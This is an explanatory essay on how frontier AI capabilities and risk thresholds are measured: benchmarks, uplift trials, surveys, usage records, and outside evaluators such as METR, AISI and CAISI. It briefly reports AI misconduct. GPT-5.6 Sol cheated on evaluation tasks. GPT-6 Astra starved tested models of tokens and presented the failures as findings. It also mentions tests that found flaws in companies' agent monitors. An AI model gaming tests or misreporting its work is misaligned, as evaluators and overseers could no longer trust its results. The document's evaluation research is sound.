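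Very long software tasks, such as those in Epoch AI's benchmark MirrorCode, can be much cheaper to grade than other long work. If the specification is exact, a computer can check the finished program against it. Models have done very well on work like this. Cotra cites agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler, and moved a large game to a new platform. The results were imperfect, but each project would have taken one person weeks or months.

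By March 2026, Cotra thought that agents already had a time horizon of over 100 hours on fully specified programming tasks. On METR's less exactly specified tasks, the best model's horizon was about 12 hours. The gap suggests that much of the difficulty in long projects lies in deciding what to build, which a full specification does in advance. Passing a fully specified test is strong evidence that a model can finish a large programming job, but much weaker evidence that it could run a research project.

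Unsolved problems avoid several faults of ordinary benchmarks. No answer key can leak, and a model that finds a correct solution cannot have memorised it. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is a benchmark of this kind. Solving one of its problems supports a strong claim about what a model can do. The results are hard to put on a scale, though, because nobody knows how long a person would have needed. If two models each solve three problems, one set may be much harder than the other. Once the solutions are public, later models can learn from them, and the problems have to be removed from the test.

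A more basic weakness of unsolved problems is that failing them doesn't rule out dangerous capabilities. A model could fail every open problem in mathematics and still be able to help somebody make a known weapon. Very long tasks have the same weakness. If an attack would take an expert 20 hours, failing a 200-hour project is little evidence that a model couldn't carry out the attack. A harder test can still rank models, but it may be too hard for failure to show that any of them is safe.

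### What linking benchmarks can and cannot do

A capability index combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, developed one because most benchmarks saturate too soon to show a long trend. Their approach, which led to the Epoch Capabilities Index, resembles item-response theory, a statistical method that exam designers use to estimate students' ability and question difficulty at the same time.

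A simple version gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = slope × (ability − difficulty).

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. On the easier one, an old model scores 50% and a newer one 88%, which puts the newer model about two units ahead. On the harder one, that newer model scores 27% and the latest model 73%, another gap of about two units. The latest model is therefore about four units ahead of the old one, even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. They can be compared through the newer model because neither benchmark was far too easy or far too hard for it.

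Following progress over many years this way takes little effort, since it uses scores that already exist. Epoch AI has used its index for this, and its *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration on several measures around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. The index is harder to interpret than a time horizon, because a person can picture a 16-hour task, while a score of 160 is meaningful only relative to other scores.

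Linking does not help when a model has passed everything. Suppose the hardest benchmark in an index has 200 tasks. One model fails two and another fails one, so they score 99% and 99.5%. With a slope of 1, the formula puts them 0.7 units apart, a gap that depends on a single task. A model that fails none would get an infinite ability estimate unless the statistician adds an assumption to keep the estimate finite, and the result then depends largely on that assumption. Adding ten easier benchmarks hardly helps, because each one shows only that the model is well above that benchmark's level.

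Anthropic's index for Claude Mythos 5.1 may already show signs of this. Its interval extended 7.0 points above the estimate but only 3.8 below, which is what we would expect if the index had many tasks the model could pass and few that it failed.

The risk is greater when forecasters convert an index score into hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examines one such conversion, which gives the best models of September 1, 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times as long as Naam's estimate from OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. The two figures describe different work, so part of the gap may be real. But the conversion would be doubtful even without OpenAI's data. With a slope of 0.6, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of about 132 hours. The longest tasks in METR's suite of 228 are less than a quarter as long, so results from that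 suite could not confirm the figure.

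## What can trials with people, surveys and records of real use show?

A time horizon measures what a model can do alone, even on long tasks. Many danger thresholds concern what people can achieve with a model's help, and test scores are only indirect evidence of that. Evaluators can get more direct evidence by running trials with people, asking users for their opinions, studying records of real use, or giving a model ordinary work and judging the results as they would an employee's.

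### Does AI help novices in a laboratory?

In a randomised uplift study, the evaluator randomly assigns people to do a task with or without AI help, so the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance. If the group with AI does better by more than chance would explain, the model is probably the reason.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest randomised trial of whether large language models (LLMs) help novices with complex laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people attempted tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from genetic material. One group could use LLMs and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed a sequence of three tasks. In the LLM group, 5.2% did so, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

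Only four or five people in each group finished, so the result is less reassuring than it looks. By the usual formula, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better, so AI could have nearly doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also found signs that AI helped novices start tasks and get further through them. A trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6% to 12%.

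Novices gained much more when they worked at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate", with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, is an odds ratio. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, above the expert virologists' average of 22.1%.

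The laboratory trial suggests that much of the difficulty of becoming a virologist lies in skills the second trial did not test. A developer who saw only the second trial might conclude that AI can turn a novice into a virologist. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because people learn to keep cells free of contamination, or to recognise healthy ones, better by watching than by reading.

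Neither trial settles what a model released today could do for a novice. If an old model helped people, a stronger one will probably help them at least as much, unless its safeguards interfere. But a stronger model might also help where an old one did not. Since mid-2025, the best models' time horizon on software tasks has grown from a few hours to about a week. Software tasks differ from laboratory work, but a null result from older models is still weak evidence about models that have improved this much. The laboratory trial also took months, and its results came out about half a year after participants finished. By then, developers will usually have a newer model to decide about.

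### Developers who will not work without AI

METR's first trial of software developers used data from February to June 2025. Experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they were allowed to use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer, according to METR (2026).

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers (ten of them from the first trial) and more than 800 tasks. AI now cut the time tasks took by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference, but METR thinks the real speedup was probably larger.

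The trial ran into trouble because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and a pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. Others ran several agents at once and could not say how long each task had taken.

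Suppose, for example, that every task takes ten hours without AI. With AI, half of the tasks take nine hours and half take two, so AI saves 45% of the time overall. If developers submit only the tasks that take nine hours with AI, the trial will show a saving of 10%. Repeating the trial with ten times as many developers would narrow the confidence interval, but the estimate would still be about 10% instead of 45%.

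METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back the tasks best suited to AI, but would be less like their normal work. Assigning each developer to work only one way would also stop them from choosing tasks selectively, but would make recruitment even harder. A randomised trial is still the best way to find out whether a model causes an improvement, but it cannot rule out a large improvement if the people who benefit most refuse to join.

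### What surveys measure

A survey is faster and cheaper than a trial, and participants don't have to give up AI. But its results depend heavily on the question. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent said that AI tools had made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Both answers can be right, because someone who makes three charts in the time that one used to take has not tripled the value of their work if only one chart was needed.

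Respondents' reliance on memory adds more uncertainty. They answered the same question about three dates, putting the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecasting 2.5 times for March 2027. The March 2025 estimate is for about the time when METR's trial found that developers worked more slowly with AI. The survey covered different people and asked about value, not speed, so the results do not directly contradict each other. Still, METR's first trial also showed that developers' estimates of their own speedup can be quite unreliable.

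People may also have reasons to prefer one answer, as Anthropic's staff did when the company surveyed them about Claude Opus 4.6. An outside body could reduce the effect of such reasons by collecting anonymous answers and publishing the exact questions with the full range of replies.

Independent judges are of little use if they lack the relevant knowledge. A virologist may know how hard a procedure is but not how to get a good answer from a model, while a heavy user of AI may not know how often laboratory work fails. Even well-informed forecasters can all make the same mistake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected AI research to accelerate substantially. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI.) The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times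 this year, well below METR's later estimate for Anthropic.

Surveys are most useful for finding effects that evaluators did not think to test, and for checking whether experienced users' impressions match what a benchmark seems to show. On their own, they are a poor way to rule out a dangerous capability, because respondents know only what they have tried, and a determined attacker might be able to make a model do something none of them has seen.

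### Records of real use

Companies already have records of what people ask their models to do and how the work turns out. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. These were tasks from OpenAI staff that would take a person two to four hours. The average covers large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models.

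Recent models can complete week-long tasks in METR's tests, and the contrast with the 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours may be due partly to METR's tasks being tidier. Staff at a company may give agents vague instructions or problems that depend on things nobody has written down. Staff also choose which tasks to give agents, so if they give a better model harder work, the success rate could stay the same even though the model is more capable.

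Success is also hard to judge. For an earlier OpenAI post under the same main title, from September, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and the company left out uncertain cases. If agents succeeded at 40 tasks, failed at 40, and left no clear outcome on 20, the reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The word "unaided" matters too, because over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in that post had needed at least one human intervention.

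Records from ordinary customers have similar gaps. Anthropic had Claude estimate the time saved in 100,000 conversations. By this estimate, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes each without AI, and Claude cut this by about 80%. But Anthropic could not see how long people spent checking the work afterwards. It first projected that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth, then lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 after allowing for failed tasks, The Decoder reported.

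METR (2026) tried a similar method on 5,305 transcripts from seven of its own technical staff, using an AI model to estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer. Estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to about 13. The figure for returning developers in METR's second trial, an 18% cut in time, is equivalent to a factor of only 1.2. The comparison is loose because the people and tools differed. The transcripts also include only work that people had chosen to do with an agent, some of which they might never have done without one.

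Companies also measure their staff's output. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day into its projects in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers achieve. Others at METR disagree with this conclusion.

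The argument depends on how much research needs code, so an exact count of code doesn't give an exact figure for the gain in research. As an illustration, separate from Kwa's own models, suppose that research output grows with the amount of code raised to a power α, while everything else stays the same. If α is 0.5, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5, or 2.8 times as much research. If α is 0.25, it gives 1.7 times as much. If half of that larger amount of code is padding, the first figure falls to 2 and the second to 1.4.

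### METR's estimate for Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how quickly a company's models improve and then estimate how much of any speedup AI caused. METR spent eleven weeks doing this at Anthropic, using internal data and about 15 interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

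The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which links scores from many benchmarks. The index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The benchmarks in the index are also saturating.

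METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. That is just short of the sustained doubling that Anthropic had looked for and not found, but METR's estimate is uncertain enough that AI's effect could be well above or below a doubling.

Readers cannot check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. The published index supports the claim that progress has sped up, but the 80% figure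 depends much more on METR's judgement.

Even people who have seen the private data can disagree about a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who went further after reading the assessment and said it looked to her as if the threshold for dramatic acceleration had already been crossed.

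This kind of study can detect a company-wide change that trials of separate tasks would miss. If the pace of progress has barely changed, the study can rule out a very large acceleration, but not easily a smaller one, because better ideas, more staff and more computing power can also affect the pace, and the change appears only after the models have been used.

### Ordinary work, judged by ordinary standards

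Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff grade the results against the requirements they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round as six models attempting 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that this does not mean the models could do 65% of the job, because requirements differ in difficulty and work that meets two-thirds of them still needs somebody to find and correct the rest. In one experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

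Epoch published another round less than a month later. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the staff standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, so anyone choosing between them for this kind of work by index score would have missed the gap.

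No task met the standard, but before the October results Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing solved tasks keeps the test useful for studying the remaining ones, but an estimate of how much of the job a model can do should include the solved tasks.

These results are good evidence that the tested models could not replace Epoch's staff on the remaining tasks without help, but much weaker evidence about whether the models speed the staff up. Suppose a task takes an employee ten hours, and a model produces a draft that meets 65% of the requirements. If the employee needs one hour to explain the task and three to correct the draft, the work gets done 2.5 times as fast, even though the model failed the task.

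Open-world evaluations take this approach further. The evaluator gives an agent a long job in a real setting, lets it deal with whatever comes up, and studies the full record of the attempt instead of reporting only a success rate. In a similar test, OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra attack a real browser under supervision. The test showed that the model could adapt its attack when it met extra defences, which a score on a fixed set of known flaws would not have shown.

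Completing a single task in an open-world evaluation can prove that a model has a capability. But a failure is hard to interpret, because a changed website or a person's delayed reply may have caused it. Open-world evaluations are also poor for comparing models, because two models will rarely face the same conditions. They can take days to run, and experts must supervise them and decide how much human help a model can get before the result no longer counts as its own.

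### One threshold, four answers

Suppose a company has promised to adopt stronger safeguards once AI at least doubles the rate at which its researchers produce useful results. It collects all four kinds of evidence on the same model. The results below are invented.

| Evidence | Result | Apparent answer | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial with engineers | Tasks take 30% less time (interval 10% to 45%) | Below | Heavy users of AI declined to take part |
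| Staff survey | Median estimate of 2.5 times | Above | Staff may have reported speed instead of value |
| Company records | Agents complete 60% of the tasks given to them, and code output is four times as high | Unclear | Staff choose the tasks, and code is only part of research |
| Ordinary work | No task meets the staff standard | Below | Correcting a draft may be faster than starting from nothing |

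A 30% cut in time makes people about 1.4 times as fast, and even a 45% cut, the top of the interval, makes them only 1.8 times as fast. The trial therefore seems to rule out a doubling for the people who took part, but not for those who refused to join. All four results could be true of the same company. Its engineers might save a modest amount of time on typical tasks and a great deal on the ones they kept out of the trial, while still having to correct everything the agents produce.

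The company should consider in which direction each method is likely to be wrong, rather than count how many results fall on each side of the threshold. The trial probably understates the effect, so its result below the threshold is weak evidence, but a result above it would have been hard to dismiss. The survey may well overstate the effect, so its result above the threshold is also weak evidence, while a median of 1.2 would have been more reassuring. The test on ordinary work measures whether the model can replace people, but the threshold is about making them faster.

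The company could learn more by measuring its overall pace of progress, as METR did at Anthropic, or by randomly assigning whole teams to work with the new model or an older one. Few engineers would object to using the older model for a month. Comparing the teams would show how much the new model adds over the older one, but the threshold is about how much AI adds in total. Until the company has better evidence of that total, it cannot rule out that it has crossed the threshold.

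## What do independent evaluators and government institutes contribute?

The company in that example chose its own tests, collected the evidence and has to interpret it. Real developers are in the same position, and a finding that a model has crossed a threshold costs them money and takes up their time. Outsiders can check their work, but people use "independent evaluation" for four different jobs.

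### Four jobs

The simplest contribution is to repeat tests that the developer has already run, though this can't show whether they were the right tests to run. Epoch AI, for instance, runs public benchmarks on models after release. A large gap between the developer's result and the outside evaluator's, such as Anthropic's 0.21 and METR's 0.51 for one model on AI research tasks, is a reason to look for weak elicitation or a difference in method.

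Evaluators can also run their own private tests, which developers cannot tune their models to pass. The evaluator, rather than the developer, then chooses the tasks, the harness and the token budget.

A third job is to review the developer's reasoning. The reviewer checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion, sometimes without testing the model. The last job is to set methods that other evaluators can follow.

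| Job | What it can reveal | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating tests | Mistakes and weak elicitation | Epoch AI, METR |
| Running private tests | Skills the developer's tests missed, or scores inflated by tuning | METR (software and AI research), Irregular (hacking), SecureBio (biology), Apollo Research (deception), the UK's AISI, the US CAISI |
| Reviewing reasoning | Conclusions that go beyond the evidence | METR, and the EU's AI Office for the confidential reports it receives |
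| Setting methods | Differences in practice that make results hard to compare | The International Network, CAISI, AISI, METR, the AI Evaluator Forum |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, divides the work differently. It lists three uses for outside assessments: confirming a developer's claims, adding an independent method, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. These overlap with the first two jobs in the table. But a reviewer who can only confirm claims provides little check on the developer, so the terms on which reviewers work matter as much as the type of work they do.

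### One evaluation from access to publication

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how a pre-release check works. OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of the model through an API, which let METR use the model without having a copy of it. METR also got a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, and could read Sol's raw reasoning. OpenAI answered a questionnaire, supplied a guide to setting up its Codex harness, and told METR about incidents in which Sol had misbehaved inside the company.

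Because METR had access to the final version, it did not have to guess whether later training had changed the results. Testing without safeguards let it tell a refusal from a lack of skill, and seeing the model's reasoning helped it spot cheating.

METR then ran its time-horizon suite, but Sol cheated too often for a reliable estimate. METR concluded from other evidence that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) places Sol below High, the level under Critical, so METR's conclusion only partly supports that rating.

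METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its text before publication. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR reports that it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

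METR's summary does not give the number of days it had with Sol. METR (2026) had API access to Claude Mythos 5.1, with visible reasoning, for ten business days. A time-horizon run takes at least one to two weeks, so this left almost no time to fix a loophole and repeat the runs in which a model cheated. METR ran only a few tasks on Mythos 5.1 and based its assessment mainly on background knowledge and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

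More testing days would not always have helped, because evaluators can also run short of hard tasks. In June, METR (2026) chose 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on Claude Mythos 5's abilities. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set the bound. METR said it would need more hard tasks ready to use.

Results can also come out too late to be of much use. METR made its observations on an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 by September 23 but didn't publish them until November 9. It found that the model was "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". When this was published, however, METR (2026) was already directing readers to a newer assessment that drew on much more internal information.

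A brief evaluation can seem to support a developer's claims more strongly than the evaluator intended. In its report on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic says external testing "produced findings consistent with" its view that the model was below the AI-research threshold. METR (2026), which tested the model on five tasks over ten business days, said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only Anthropic's might think METR had verified that the model was below the threshold.

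### What a reviewer of the reasoning can find

Reviewers need documents more than time with the model. For its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic was going to make to the public report.

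The review of Anthropic's August report found a problem that no test of a model could have revealed. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

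The difference in wording matters because a doubling was one of the signs Anthropic looked for when deciding whether it had crossed its threshold. The public sentence accurately reported the central estimate, but it made a near tie look like a clear negative, and only someone with the private version could have noticed.

A reviewer can still be limited by what the developer chooses to write down. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed another part of the August report, on AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* calls the work relatively lightweight because the reviewers relied only on the company's internal version of the report. They could judge whether its argument held together, but not whether Anthropic had left out contrary evidence.

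### Evaluators inside the company

One way to deal with omissions is to let evaluators look for the evidence themselves. METR tried a form of this from February 16 to March 16, 2026, in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* adds that METR wrote each company a private report, and that the companies could decide what non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

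METR and other evaluators have also tested the systems that companies use to monitor their own agents. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week exercises, one at Anthropic in March and one at OpenAI in October with a researcher from Redwood Research. Both found new vulnerabilities in the company's monitoring, which a test of the model alone would have missed.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between the company's understanding of its systems and that of outside evaluators. Six METR staff received company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

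The new terms also give Anthropic less control over publication. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote their review under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto it or remove any part of it, though the company did neither. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto METR's findings under the new arrangement. It can still require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

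METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny. METR saw employee surveys and data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, though Lorica notes that its access to internal systems had limits. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

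METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than a report with silent omissions because readers can see which conclusions they have to take on trust.

In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. I think "oversight" is too strong a word, because METR can report a problem but cannot make Anthropic fix it.

 

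Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stresses that besides access, evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

### A standard for evaluators

These arrangements differ between agreements, and evaluators negotiating alone may accept poor terms just to get access. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written a common standard called AEF-1. Members that follow it can all point to the same minimum terms. SecureBio, which helped to write the standard, describes how it applies each part.

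| Part of AEF-1 | What SecureBio does |
|---|---|
| Sufficient access | Tests a version as close as possible to the one the developer will release, asks for another without safeguards, and says publicly if its access was inadequate |
| Conflicts of interest | Sometimes accepts money to cover costs, but never on condition of a particular result, and discloses whether it was paid |
| Control of the analysis | Chooses the methods and writes its own report, then shows it to the developer before publication so that confidential information can be identified and removed |
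| Transparent methods | Reports the tests, harness, tools, settings, results and length of access |
| Sensitive information | Withholds hazardous details and trade secrets, and says whether this affects the conclusions |

SecureBio does not let developers redact results to hide poor performance or other unfavourable findings. OpenAI's agreement with METR over Sol had no such written protection and relied on an informal understanding.

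SecureBio has added its own rules, mostly to keep its tests from leaking. It keeps a holdout set of tasks that it shares with nobody, and regularly compares models' scores on those tasks with their scores on the rest. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 shared tasks but only 60 of 100 holdout tasks of the same difficulty. The gap is about three standard errors, too large to be explained by chance, so probably either the shared tasks have leaked or the developer has tuned the model to them.

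It also puts canary strings, distinctive pieces of text, into its test files so that it can search for leaked copies. Developers receive overall scores instead of results for each task, which makes it harder for them to work on the questions their model failed. But they also can't check the grading of individual answers, and graders make mistakes, as the faulty answer keys in public benchmarks show.

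Where publication is appropriate, SecureBio issues its own report or statement alongside the developer's, and corrects it if it later finds errors. Such a report or statement would have helped with Opus 5.5, where the developer's one-line summary of external testing could easily mislead readers. The obvious weakness of AEF-1 is that it binds evaluators but not developers, so a developer that dislikes its terms can hire someone else.

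### What governments can do that others cannot

Government institutes do much the same testing as private evaluators, but they can draw on classified information. An institute that works with intelligence agencies can test whether a model can produce non-public information about weapons or attacks, while a non-profit usually lacks the knowledge to write such a test. Some governments can also compel a company to cooperate.

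| | UK AISI | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | A body within the government | Part of NIST, in the Department of Commerce | The EU's AI Act |
| Access to models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers | Can demand it in some cases |
| Secret knowledge | Works with the National Cyber Security Centre | Can test in classified settings | Member states keep control of national security |
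| What it publishes | Results for named models, and methods | Evaluations of Chinese models, and methods | Guidance for developers, while full model reports stay confidential |

The EU has the strongest legal powers. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the information provided is not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the law, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. The Office can request access through an API or other technical means. These powers have applied since August 2026, but they are investigative, and a developer does not need the Office's approval before each release. The Office also uses outside help, including technical assistance from METR.

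The International Network has no such powers. The US institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, founded it in November 2024, and its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It has since dropped "Safety Institutes" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), it has also refocused on the science of evaluation. Members contribute advice on particular problems. France's institute, for example, wrote about what to prioritise when time, staff and computing power are short. AISI reports that the French institute's first recommendation is to establish how the result will affect a decision.

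### The UK's test of Mythos Preview

AISI's April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview shows what an institute can add. Anthropic had withheld the model from general release because of its hacking ability, so most outsiders could not check whether it was as capable as the company said. AISI had early access. It could also compare the model with older ones on the same tasks, an advantage that the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out.

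The first part of the evaluation used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges, with up to 50 million tokens for each. No model could complete any challenge at that level before April 2025.

AISI then used The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network, to see whether the model could combine these skills. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, so these figures are lower bounds.

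Three successes in ten attempts are consistent, by an exact calculation, with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a month later, a newer version of the model finished the same attack in six of ten attempts, which is consistent with a rate from 26% to 88%. The two ranges overlap so much that these counts alone can't show that the newer version was better at this attack.

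In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had been given a way in. The simulations had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so AISI did not claim that it could defeat a well-defended system. The first version of the model failed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI did not treat this as evidence that the model was bad at such attacks, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching the equipment.

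### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4

Also in April, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so CAISI could test it without the company's permission. NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) on May 1.

CAISI combined its results into an overall measure of capability and estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. That would make it roughly as capable as the best of them were in late summer 2025. It was also the most capable Chinese model the centre had tested, and did particularly well in mathematics, software engineering and natural science, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

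A figure like this helps a government judge how long it has before a dangerous skill spreads to models that anyone can download and modify. If a restricted American model gained such a skill in April, an eight-month lag would suggest that an open model might have it by December. But an overall lag is a poor guide to any one skill, because a model that is eight months behind on average could be only three months behind in the skill that matters. CAISI has since assessed a newer Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

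### What changed in American testing in 2026

At the start of the year, American testing before release covered Anthropic and OpenAI, which had signed agreements in 2024. CAISI's priorities in March were mostly commercial and strategic: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries (NIST, 2026). The list does not mention testing American models before release.

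On May 5 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models for national-security risks before release and in classified settings, according to Machine Herald's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026). NIST reports that CAISI also agreed to help the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI systems before buying them. By October, companies including Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

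More companies now take part, but testing before release still depends on voluntary agreements. The government has more leverage when it tests models it is considering buying, because a company that refuses could lose the sale. The public may learn little from any of this testing. Classified testing is the best way to find out whether a model contains secret information, but it shows outsiders the least about how the government reached its conclusion.

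### Can outsiders be independent?

The most common objection is that evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on its model evaluations, and METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, which anyone could download. Evaluators can also test public American models without the developer's permission, but only after release and usually with the safeguards on.

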